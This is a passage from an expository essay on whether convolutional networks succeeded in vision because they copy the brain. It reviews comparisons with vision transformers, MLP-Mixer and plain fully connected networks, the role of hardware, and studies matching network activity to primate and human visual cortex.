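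A support vector machine, which classifies an image by comparing it with selected training examples, came close to LeNet-5's accuracy. Its error was between 1.1 and 1.4 per cent, and scrambling the pixels of every image by the same rule would not have changed that. It needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, compared with about 400,000 for LeNet-5, although a compressed version needed only 650,000. By 1998, a general method could therefore nearly match convolution on simple images with plenty of examples. Nobody ran an equally careful comparison on ImageNet in 2012.

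### Did the chips choose the winner?

Convolution may have won partly because it suited the machines of the time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases where an idea succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Its main example is the long neglect of deep networks. Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely in sequence and must keep fetching numbers from memory, which makes them slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks require. GPUs, built for graphics and video games, are far better at these calculations, and researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) likewise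 calls the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware".

This is a better explanation of why neural networks took so long to succeed than of why convolutional networks did better than other kinds. Matrix multiplication is also the main operation in a fully connected network, and Hooker's list of early GPU work includes large fully connected networks that read digits very well. GPUs were not made for convolution either, and Krizhevsky and colleagues had to write their own highly optimised program for it.

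Convolution did save memory, and memory limited the size of AlexNet. The layer sizes imply that the five convolutional layers had about 2.3 million weights, 4 per cent of the total, but did 92 per cent of the multiplications. The first layer used each weight at 3,025 positions. If every position had had its own weights, the five layers would have needed about 666 million. Training also stores a gradient and a running average for each weight, so at four bytes per number the whole network would have taken up about 8.7 gigabytes, more than the 6 gigabytes its two GPUs had in total. A fully connected first layer with the same number of units would have needed 44 billion weights.

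Other designs of AlexNet's size therefore could not have competed on AlexNet's hardware. Google's 16,000-core network came closer to the missing comparison because its units looked at local patches of the image but did not share weights. But it learned its features from unlabelled video frames, so any difference from AlexNet could be due to the training instead of the design.

Luck explains only part of this. A design that reuses its weights saves memory on almost any computer, and LeCun and colleagues made that point in 1998, before GPUs mattered to the field. Luck mattered more for designs that GPUs handle badly. Hooker's example is capsule networks, proposed in 2017 to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as poor handling of rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers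 could now put other designs at a similar disadvantage. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and it is also hard to know what rivals convolutional networks might have faced in 2012.

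## Vision networks without convolution

Researchers have since run the comparison that was missing in 2012, by removing parts of the convolutional design. Some removed convolution from every layer but the first, and others removed everything that depends on which pixels are neighbours. Networks with fewer built-in assumptions about images have needed more training images, but with enough of them, networks that keep only a little of the design have matched convolutional networks. A plain fully connected network has done so on small, simple photographs but not on ImageNet.

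### Two results from 1989

The first comparison, in LeCun's *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989), used only 480 images: 12 mouse-drawn examples of each digit, each placed at four neighbouring horizontal positions. LeCun trained five networks on 320 of the images and tested them on the other 160. All five classified every training image correctly, so their accuracy differed only on the test images.

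| Network | Hidden layers | Adjustable numbers | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | None | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | One, fully connected | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | Two, locally connected | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | One convolutional, one locally connected | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | Two convolutional | 1,060 | 98.4% |

Going from full to local connections added 1.5 percentage points, and sharing weights in both hidden layers added another 9.9. Net-5 also had about four times as many connections as Net-3, so sharing may not account for the whole second gain. The test also suited shared weights because it mostly measured how well a network handled small shifts. LeCun split the images at random, so about 97 per cent of the test images would have had a shifted copy of the same drawing in the training set.

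Martin and Pittman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, presented at a conference the same year. They used up to 35,200 digits from bank cheques to compare a fully connected network with 62,210 adjustable numbers, a locally connected one with 77,250 and one with shared weights and only 4,857. Local connections and shared weights improved accuracy only slightly, and mainly when the training set was small. The best networks misread 4 per cent of new digits, close to a person's 3.4 per cent on the same images. Martin and Pittman advised developers to spend limited resources on a large, representative training set instead of on trying out designs.

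That result fit the scaling explanation, 30 years before Sutton's essay. But the test gave convolution little chance to help. Martin and Pittman pointed out that the networks did not need to recognise digits in different positions, because the digits had already been separated and scaled to a standard size. The networks' error rates were also close to a person's, which left little room for one design to beat another. Photographs are a harder test, because objects can appear anywhere and at any size.

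### Patches and attention

The best-known alternative to convolution, the transformer, came from machine translation rather than neuroscience. Google researchers introduced it in 2017. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applied it to photographs with as few changes as possible.

The vision transformer first cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. Each patch contains 768 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. The network multiplies these by a grid of learned weights, the same for every patch, to get a list of numbers that describes the patch. It then adds a second learned list that depends on the patch's position. These position lists start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network must learn the layout of the image from examples.

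The patches then exchange information through an operation called attention. From its current description, each patch $i$ produces three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The network compares the query of one patch with the keys of all the patches, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\big)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

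Here $d$ is the length of a query. The output $o_i$ mixes information from the whole image, with the most coming from the patches whose keys best match the query. Unlike in a convolution, where the weight between two places depends only on the distance and direction between them, the weight in attention depends on what the two patches contain, so a patch showing an ear can draw on a patch showing a tail at the other end of the picture. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel, then passes each patch through a small fully connected network. The smallest standard version has 12 layers, and the largest has 32. An extra list of numbers, which takes part in attention but belongs to no patch, collects the information used to name the object.

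The trained networks had learned some of the structure that engineers build into convolutional ones. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position lists, as did patches in the same row or column. In the early layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only to nearby patches, much as a small filter does. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out the position lists, accuracy in a quick test on ImageNet fell only from 64.2 to 61.4 per cent. Even without information about their positions, the patches apparently contain most of what a network needs to name an object.

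### The effect of the pretraining set

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their networks on labelled image collections of different sizes, the largest being Google's JFT-300M. They then fine-tuned the networks by briefly continuing their training on ImageNet, the collection used for the final test. The table shows how often a network's first guess on ImageNet was right, a stricter measure than the five guesses allowed in the 2012 contest.

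| Pretraining set | Images | Base, 86 million weights | Large, 307 million weights | Huge, 632 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | Not reported |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

Trained on 1.3 million images, the large vision transformer did worse than the base version. Both did worse than ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2015 with connections that let signals skip layers. With 303 million images, each increase in model size improved the results, and the best vision transformers overtook the ResNets.

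In a second experiment, the team trained both kinds of network on 9, 30, 90 and 303 million images from JFT-300M, without extra measures against overfitting. The ranking changed between 9 million images, where a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed, and 90 million, where it did better. A larger transformer and ResNet followed the same pattern.

The vision transformers also needed less computation when data were plentiful. One reached 87.1 per cent accuracy after about 1,570 exaFLOPs of pretraining (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), while the largest ResNet in the comparison needed about 3,310 to reach 87.2 per cent. Across five test sets, vision transformers matched ResNets with between a quarter and a half of the computation. Putting a convolutional network in front of the transformer helped small models but not large ones. The team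 concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

These results are close to what the scaling explanation predicts. They are awkward for the copying explanation, because a design for translating sentences overtook one inspired by the visual cortex at vision. They also agree with the structure explanation, since the vision transformer needed more data than convolutional networks and learned some of the structure that those networks have built in.

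### Taking out attention as well

Attention also turned out to be unnecessary. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby et al., 2021) kept the patches but replaced attention with two small fully connected networks in each layer. One processes each patch separately, using the same weights for all patches. The other combines information across patches, one feature at a time, using learned weights that depend on the patches' positions but not their contents.

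After pretraining on JFT-300M, the largest Mixer reached 87.9 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 88.6 for the best vision transformer and 87.5 for a large ResNet. Training it took 1,010 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 2,300 for the transformer and 9,900 for the ResNet, though the ResNet used a slower training method. The Mixer did worse with less data. Trained on ImageNet alone, the base Mixer reached 76.4 per cent and the equivalent vision transformer 79.7. A larger Mixer reached only 71.8 because it overfitted.

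Tolstikhin and colleagues also trained networks on scrambled photographs. In one version they rearranged the patches, and the pixels inside each patch, by the same rule in every image. The Mixer learned exactly as well as before, while a ResNet's accuracy dropped sharply. In the other version they scrambled pixels across the whole image, so each patch contained pixels from all over the photograph. The Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45 per cent and the ResNet's by about 75 per cent. The Mixer therefore still depends on each patch being a compact piece of the picture, though not on where the patch is.

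### A plain fully connected network

That last dependence disappears if a network takes in the whole image as a single list of pixels. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained such networks with modern methods. They found no published ImageNet result for a plain fully connected network, although much of deep learning theory is about these networks. To limit the number of weights, they reduced large photographs to 64 by 64 pixels.

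Without pretraining, the networks did badly. When trained on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, the best one reached 75.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.2 per cent for ResNet18, a small convolutional network. On ImageNet it reached 31.7 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent for ResNet18, which received the photographs at full resolution.

After pretraining on 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, a network with 124 million weights reached 94.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, the easier task. This was slightly more than ResNet18 had achieved without pretraining, but the network had trained on about 240 times as many photographs. On ImageNet it reached only 43.3 per cent, or 51.5 when the researchers averaged its predictions over 100 crops of each test image. They suspected that the network had trouble finding the object, since ImageNet's objects are often off-centre, whereas those in CIFAR-10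 usually fill the middle of the picture. Shared filters help a convolutional network find off-centre objects.

The pretraining relied heavily on data augmentation, which included random crops, mirror images and blends of two pictures. A fully connected network pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation reached 69.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network of the same size did better with augmentation and no pretraining. Augmentation also made the learned filters more local. It supplied some knowledge about images, so scale did not replace that knowledge on its own.

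The lack of built-in structure also affected how best to spend a computing budget. Bachmann and colleagues estimated the best number of weights $P$ and of training images $N$ for a given amount of computation $C$:

$$P\propto C^{0.35},\qquad N\propto C^{0.65}$$

With ten times the computation, a fully connected network should therefore have about 2.2 times as many weights and be trained on about 4.5 times as many images. For transformers trained on text, earlier work had found that both the weights and the data should grow by about 3.2 times. When the number of images, $N$, was the bottleneck, the error on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 categories, fell roughly as $N^{-0.35}$. At that rate, halving the error takes about seven times as many images. The error was still falling at 12 million images, but the study does not show whether a plain network would catch up on ImageNet with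 hundreds of millions.

### Fairer comparisons

By 2021 many researchers had concluded that transformers scale better than convolutional networks. Two later studies suggest that much of the difference came from comparing new transformers with old convolutional networks.

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modernised a 50-layer ResNet one step at a time. They followed the design of the Swin transformer, a vision transformer that had already borrowed from convolution by limiting attention to local windows, but they added no attention to their own network.

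| Change | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| Training methods from vision transformers | 78.8% |
| More of the computation in the third of its four stages | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4 by 4 patches | 79.5% |
| Each filter works on one feature map; more feature maps | 80.5% |
| Wider layers inside each block | 80.6% |
| Filters moved to the start of each block and enlarged to 7 by 7 | 80.6% |
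| Fewer non-linear functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |

Half of the 5.3-point gain came from changes to training alone, including 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a newer version of Adam and stronger augmentation. By the last row, the network was more accurate than a Swin transformer that needed a similar amount of computation. Moving the filters had lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Enlarging them to 7 by 7 recovered that loss, but still larger filters brought no further gain. The finished family of networks, called ConvNeXt, reached 87.8 per cent at best.

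Researchers also added convolution to transformers. *CvT* (2021) describes one such hybrid, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images. It reached 87.7 per cent accuracy with 277 million weights, while a plain vision transformer with 307 million weights and about the same computation per image reached 85.2. Some built-in convolution still helped at that amount of data.

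*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, by Smith, Brock and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), provides the closest comparison at very large scale. The team pretrained NFNet, a convolutional design published at about the same time as the first vision transformers, on about 4 billion labelled images. They kept the design unchanged but varied the network's depth and width and the length of training, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core hours. On logarithmic scales, errors fell in a straight line as computation increased, as they do for language models.

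| Network | Design | Pretraining, TPU-v4 core hours | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Vision transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Vision transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Vision transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

More augmentation during fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4 per cent. Smith and colleagues concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs.

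The match is not exact. Other teams had trained the transformers on an earlier collection of 3 billion images and on older chips, so the hours for transformers are estimates. NFNets were also optimised for TPU-v4 and run less efficiently on other hardware. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label, which limits what any network can score and may hide real differences. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea that convolution becomes a handicap at large scale. Transformers had earlier outperformed ResNets partly because they used engineering from 2020, while the ResNets used engineering from 2015.

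### Learning the filters from data

A fully connected network trained in the ordinary way on a modest dataset does not usually discover something like convolution, though it might be expected to if general learning can replace convolution. Bachmann and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which researchers struggled to get good results from fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, even with better networks as teachers. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which researchers trained a convolutional network, then removed the constraints on its weights so that it could continue learning as a fully connected network. It did well if it had trained long enough as a convolutional network first. Good weights for a fully connected network therefore exist, but they are hard to find by training from random weights.

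Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, made them easier to find by changing the training method. His starting point was that a good network should have a short description, and a network with few connections is shorter to describe. The classic way to get one, called LASSO, adds a penalty to the loss $L$ for the total size of the weights:

$$L(w)+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any connection that does not reduce the loss enough to offset its penalty shrinks to zero. Fully connected networks trained on images with a variant of this method kept mostly local connections, although they had no information about which pixels were neighbours. They reached 85.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, at the time a record for fully connected networks, and 59.6 per cent on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is about ten points above that of the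 later fully connected networks without pretraining and eight points below that of ResNet18. The networks learned locality, the part of the design that comes from physiology, but Neyshabur does not report that they learned to share weights.

Whether a fully connected network learns convolutional structure also depends on the images it is trained on. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-Driven Emergence of Convolutional Structure in Neural Networks*, trained small fully connected networks on artificial patterns with the same statistics at every position. When the patterns had sharp edges, units developed local filters, and similar filters appeared at different positions, as in a convolutional layer. The local filters did not form when the patterns had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. This supports Richards's suggestion that uniform statistics can substitute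 for weight sharing, but adds the condition that the images have edges.

These experiments fit the structure explanation well. Networks can learn local filters from images, with no template from the brain, if the images have the right statistics and either the training method or the amount of data favors such filters. Convolution makes the filters local by design, so the network doesn't have to learn this from data.

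### The designs in use in 2026

Transformers have become the default for large vision models. Seol complained in July 2026 that state-of-the-art systems use the same basic design to parse text, classify pixels and transcribe speech. Meta released DINOv3, a leading example in vision, in August 2025. It is a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights, trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images. Meta also used it to train smaller networks, including some ConvNeXts, for people with less computing power.

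Multimodal models take in both pictures and text, and most of those with published designs process the pictures with a vision transformer. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, both from 2025, do this and then pass the result to a language model. Companies publish much less about how their strongest closed models process images.

Seol blames this uniformity on hardware, arguing that GPUs made the transformer the easiest choice. Hardware probably did help, but vision transformers also needed less computation than the ResNets of their day, and Smith and colleagues mention that engineers can use similar components for images and text. A company that already has the software and expertise to train a huge language model has good reason to use a transformer for images too, even if a convolutional network would be just as accurate.

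Convolution has remained more common in small detectors that find objects in live video. The widely used YOLO family still relies mainly on convolutional layers, although YOLOv12, released in February 2025, gave attention a central role. RF-DETR, another real-time detector from 2025, uses a vision transformer throughout its main network. Convolution has survived partly because attention requires so much computation. In a plain vision transformer, every patch exchanges information with every other. Doubling the width and height of an image with 196 patches raises the number of patches to 784 and the number of pairs from about 38,000 to about 615,000, a 16-fold increase, while the computation in a convolutional layer only quadruples. Detectors often need high resolution to find small objects, so many transformers for this task restrict attention to local windows or use other shortcuts.

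### How much data replaces the design

Convolutional networks lose their advantage over vision transformers somewhere between about 10 million and 100 million labelled images, depending on the training method. Without measures against overfitting, transformers were well behind at 9 million images. With such measures, they roughly matched convolutional networks at 14 million, where Tolstikhin and colleagues report accuracies of 85.4 per cent for a large ResNet, 85.3 for a vision transformer and 84.2 for a Mixer. With training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, the best convolutional network they list reached 86.5 per cent, compared with 79.7 for the base vision transformer, but the convolutional network was also larger and used higher-resolution images.

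Vision transformers need many images for pretraining but can then learn a new task from few. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested their networks on 19 tasks with only 1,000 training images each, including medical and satellite pictures. The largest vision transformer averaged 77.6 per cent and the ResNet 76.3, because both had been pretrained on 303 million photographs. Someone with a small collection of X-rays can therefore use a transformer that somebody else has pretrained. Convolution still matters most to people who have to train a network from scratch, or whose images are so unlike ordinary photographs that pretraining doesn't help.

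The successful replacements also keep parts of the convolutional design. Liu and colleagues note that splitting an image into patches and applying the same weights to each is a convolution with large filters that do not overlap. Tolstikhin and colleagues likewise describe the Mixer as a very special kind of convolutional network. Vision transformers and Mixers therefore still have local connections and shared weights in their first layer, and they share weights across patches in later layers. They drop the gradual pooling and the use of small overlapping filters in every layer, the features that most resemble Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. Of the networks discussed here, only the plain fully connected one dropped local connections and weight sharing completely, and it still misclassified almost half of ImageNet after training on 12 million images.

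At large scale, vision networks without convolution, the circuit copied from the brain, have not stayed behind convolutional networks, although the copying explanation predicted that they would. Few researchers had enough data to discover this in 2012. AlexNet's main training set of 1.2 million photographs was roughly a tenth of what vision transformers later needed to match convolutional networks, and those transformers also benefited from eight more years of progress in training methods. For a network learning only from AlexNet's set, convolution was close to indispensable.

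## Comparisons with brain recordings and human errors

Transformers now recognise objects as well as convolutional networks do, but a defender of the copying explanation can also point to brain recordings. Since 2014, researchers have repeatedly found that activity inside trained convolutional networks resembles activity in the ventral stream, although nobody had adjusted the networks' filters to match recordings. For this resemblance to show that the networks work because they compute what the cortex computes, it has to come from the copied design and also be what makes the networks accurate. The evidence is mixed on the first point and mostly negative on the second.

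### Two ways to measure resemblance

To measure neural predictivity, researchers show the same images to an animal or a person and feed them to a network. In monkeys they usually record from electrodes in the brain. In people they usually use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of activity in small cubes of brain tissue, each containing a great many neurons. They then use regression to build a stand-in for each recorded neuron (or cube) out of the network's units:

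$$\hat y_n(s)=c_n+\sum_j w_{nj}\,\phi_j(s)$$

Here $\phi_j(s)$ is the activity of unit $j$ for image $s$, and $\hat y_n(s)$ is the predicted response of neuron $n$. The researchers fit the weights $w_{nj}$ and the constant $c_n$ to the responses to some of the images, without changing the network. They then test the predictions on images they held back.

The usual score is the share of the explainable variance, which is the variation that the model predicts divided by the share that is repeatable:

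$$\text{score}_n=\frac{r_n^2}{\rho_n}$$

where $r_n$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the held-back images, and $\rho_n$ is the repeatable share. If the correlation is 0.6 and 72 per cent of the variation is repeatable, the score is 0.36 divided by 0.72, or 50 per cent.

Representational similarity analysis does not match units to neurons at all. For each pair of images, researchers calculate how different the two patterns of activity are in the brain, and do the same for the network. A common measure of difference is

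$$D(s,t)=1-\mathrm{corr}\big(\phi(s),\phi(t)\big)$$

The 62 images form 1,891 pairs, so each system yields a list of 1,891 differences. The score is the correlation between the two lists. It is high if pairs of images that produce similar responses in the brain also do so in the network.

Regression is a more lenient test than similarity analysis. Suppose 100 of a network's 10,000 units behave like IT neurons and the rest do something unrelated. Regression can give large weights to the 100 and almost none to the others, so the network may score very well. Similarity analysis in its basic form fits no weights and includes all 10,000 units, so the same network may score badly.

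### Better recognition, better prediction

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, by Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), made these comparisons popular. The team recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, faces and planes, at many positions, sizes and angles, in front of unrelated backgrounds. Each image was shown for 100 milliseconds, and the team counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared, so the recordings mostly captured the fast first sweep of signals.

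The team then generated thousands of small convolutional networks with random filters. The networks differed in 57 settings, including the number of layers, the size of the patches and the kind of pooling. Networks that were better at sorting the objects into categories were also better at predicting IT responses. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with random settings and 0.78 among networks with settings optimized for accuracy. No single setting predicted the match to IT nearly as well as accuracy did.

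Next, Yamins and colleagues searched for a much more accurate network, using a separate set of images with different objects. The four-layer network they found was about as accurate as a classifier that used recordings from IT neurons. It predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. Its second-highest layer matched V4 best, at 51.7 per cent.

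HMAX, one of the earlier models in the comparison, was designed to model the ventral stream and had receptive fields about as large as those in IT. It predicted IT no better than a model of V2 did. Searching for accuracy without using recordings therefore came closer to IT than deliberately imitating the ventral stream had.

Accuracy alone was not enough to predict IT responses well either. An imaginary observer that always knew the right category predicted them less well than the four-layer network did, so IT responses contain more than category labels. Yamins and colleagues concluded that accuracy and a hierarchical design together produce the match. But nearly all their serious candidates were convolutional, so they could not tell whether the design had to include convolution.

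### Resemblance before training

Researchers can separate the effect of a network's design from that of its training by recording its activity before it has learned anything. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University did this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, published in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built dozens of convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks with random weights, and greatly increased the number of features in the last layer. They compared the networks' activity with recordings from V4 and IT in macaques and with functional MRI from people.

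All three designs improved as they gained features, but the convolutional networks improved far more. Some untrained convolutional networks rivalled AlexNet, the trained network in the comparison, at predicting activity in macaque IT. In people, they approached AlexNet's performance in early visual cortex and reached about 70 per cent of it in higher areas. SciTechDaily reported that the untrained networks rivalled conventional AI systems, which generally train on "millions or billions of images", but AlexNet was 13 years old by then and had trained on only 1.2 million.

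The filters were untrained, but the researchers still fitted a regression to the brain data, and a network with many more random features gives that regression more predictors. However, transformers and fully connected networks with equally many features did much worse, so the number of features cannot be the full explanation, and the convolutional design also contributed.

Kazemian and colleagues identified part of that contribution. The match got worse when they scrambled the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a compact patch, and also when they removed the step that sets negative values to zero. Local patches and thresholds both have precedents in the recordings from the 1950s and 1960s, so this is the best evidence in the brain comparisons for the copying explanation. Wang and Ponce (2025), in the commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*,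 also interpret the study as showing that structure alone helps explain the match.

However, a simple classifier trained to recognise types of scene did far worse with the best untrained network's features than with AlexNet's. Bonner argued that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, changes to the architecture alone could not produce brain-like systems. That is a fair argument about resemblance to the brain, but it does not extend to recognition, where AlexNet's training made a large difference. He also suggested that starting with the right architecture could make learning much faster. This is plausible, but a comparison of untrained networks cannot show it.

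Other studies had found similar results. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) compared two versions of AlexNet and found that the untrained one resembled IT more than the trained one did. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (Kuhn et al.) used an evolutionary search to find convolutional designs that matched brain data. Even with random weights, these designs scored higher than trained classifiers on both regression and similarity analysis. Here too, the recordings had shaped the networks, because the search used them to choose the designs. After ordinary training, the designs chosen to match late ventral areas became competitive classifiers, which shows that a brain-matched design can work well, but not that it works better than others.

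Some results of this kind depend heavily on the analysis. Leutenegger (2026), an independent researcher, reported in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* that a convolutional network resembled human V1 more before training than after. The similarity scores were 0.053 untrained and 0.022 trained, for 720 photographs and three people. He later added a note withdrawing the claim that this result was robust. The difference disappeared when the images had the same resolution as in training. In a further analysis at the higher resolution, putting all the units on the same scale gave the trained network a slight lead. The scores also mean less than they seem to, because each photograph's brightness alone matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, with a score of 0.054. In a higher area that responds to objects, the trained network had a small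 advantage, which remained when the units were on the same scale.

### What training adds

The evidence for training is more consistent in higher areas than in V1. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks, with between 8 and 201 layers, to functional MRI from 24 people viewing 62 images. The team tested each network with random weights and after training on ImageNet. They also adjusted the importance of each network's features to fit the brain data, testing the result on people and images not used in the adjustment. The table shows how much of the explainable variation in human IT the networks captured on average, measured by similarity analysis.

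| | Features as they are | Features reweighted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | about 20% | 48% |

Training and reweighting each improved the match to IT, and doing both improved it far more than either did alone. Storrs and colleagues inferred that training gives the networks features that are important in IT, but in the wrong proportions. After both steps, the differences between the nine designs were no larger than the differences between people. Three of the networks predicted a person's data about as well as other people's data did. The match didn't improve with depth or with accuracy on ImageNet, where the networks' error rates ranged from 4.9 to 20.9 per cent.

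All nine networks were convolutional. Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared a much wider range in 2024, in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. They tested 224 models against functional MRI data, selecting models that differed in one property but were roughly alike in others. According to an earlier version, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well in these controlled comparisons, as did models trained for very different tasks. The choice of training images made the biggest difference.

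This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the match comes mainly from a copied circuit. But Conwell and colleagues also warned against reading too much into equal scores. Many models predicted the brain equally well despite clear differences in their internal activity, which suggests that the standard methods for linking models to brains are too flexible. A regression that flexible may also hide a real advantage of one design.

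Most comparisons use already trained networks that differ in many ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training eight versions of DINOv3, Meta's vision transformer that learns without labels. They varied the model's size, the amount of training and the type of image. They then used the models' activity to predict functional MRI recordings from eight people and magnetic recordings from four.

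Training raised the average correlation with the functional MRI data from 0.03 to 0.09. These averages include many parts of the brain that respond little to images, and the correlation at the best-predicted spot reached 0.45. The correlation reached half its final value after about 2 per cent of training, which was still about 800 million images. Areas near the front of the brain took longer to match than early visual areas.

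Size helped much less. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, a gain of about 11 per cent from a 52-fold increase in size. To test whether the type of image matters, the team trained three models of the same size on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs of the human world, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope pictures of cells. All three became more like the brain during training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs came closest, even in V1.

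Raugel and colleagues also found that seven other vision models, including convolutional ones, scored higher after training. Scores were similar across the trained models but varied more across the untrained ones. This helps reconcile the study with Kazemian's. A network's design affects how brain-like it is at the start, and training then brings the scores of different designs closer together.

### The order of the layers

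In a trained network, the early layers usually predict V1 best and the later layers predict IT best. People often cite this as evidence that engineers copied the cortical hierarchy layer by layer, but the order seems to depend on training or fitting as well as on the design.

DINOv3 developed this order without the repeated pooling of a classic convolutional network. After training, its early layers tended to match areas near V1, and its late layers tended to match areas further away. Before training, the order was reversed, with the deepest layers best matching early visual areas. In the networks that Storrs and colleagues tested, training alone did not produce the order. The best layers for V1 and IT were at about the same depth, 59 and 56 per cent of the way through the network. The order appeared only after the researchers reweighted the features to fit the brain data, which moved the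 best layers to 48 and 70 per cent.

A network that accurately predicts activity in the visual areas doesn't necessarily share their organisation. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on functional MRI from areas V1 to V4 instead of on object labels. One network had a single chain of layers for all four areas, and another had a separate branch for each. The branched network predicted the areas accurately without learning a hierarchy across them. This doesn't show that the cortex lacks a hierarchy, for which there is separate anatomical evidence.

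### Where the match stalls

Lindsey and Issa (2024) note that, beyond a certain point, further gains in object recognition stopped improving networks' predictions of primate neurons. They therefore looked for principles other than accuracy that might make models more like the visual system. In 2014 it was reasonable to hope that the most accurate networks would remain the best models of IT, as they should if they became accurate by computing what IT computes.

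In 2023, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported that, in three experiments with recordings from monkeys, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be worse at predicting IT activity. Their maps of neural activity suggested that this was because the more accurate networks relied on different parts of the image from those that drove the neurons.

To study the same question, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025). As models and datasets grew, the match to neural recordings levelled off, while the match to human choices kept improving. Designs with more built-in assumptions about images, such as convolutional networks, needed less computation to reach a given neural match. The trend in neural match can be flat, falling or rising,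 depending on the recordings and the models. Raugel and colleagues found that it was still rising slightly for DINOv3. None of these studies found the steady rise in neural match that the 2014 result had led people to expect.

The usual scores may also be too generous. In their 2026 paper *Reverse Predictivity*, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed the usual regression, using neurons in macaque IT to predict a network's units. Networks that predicted the neurons well contained many units that the neurons predicted poorly. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. As in the earlier example of 10,000 units, ordinary neural predictivity does not penalise a network for computing things that the brain does not.

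Unusual images can also reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, a study from February 2026, used photographs to fit models of human visual areas and then tested them on artificial images. On new photographs, AlexNet explained more of the variance in lower areas and a vision transformer explained more in higher ones, by at most 10 percentage points. On the artificial images, the transformer explained more in every area, by up to 25 points. AlexNet is a much older network, so the gap may not be due to convolution. But a design closer to the visual cortex should have kept its lead in the lower areas, where the resemblance to Hubel and Wiesel's cells is greatest.

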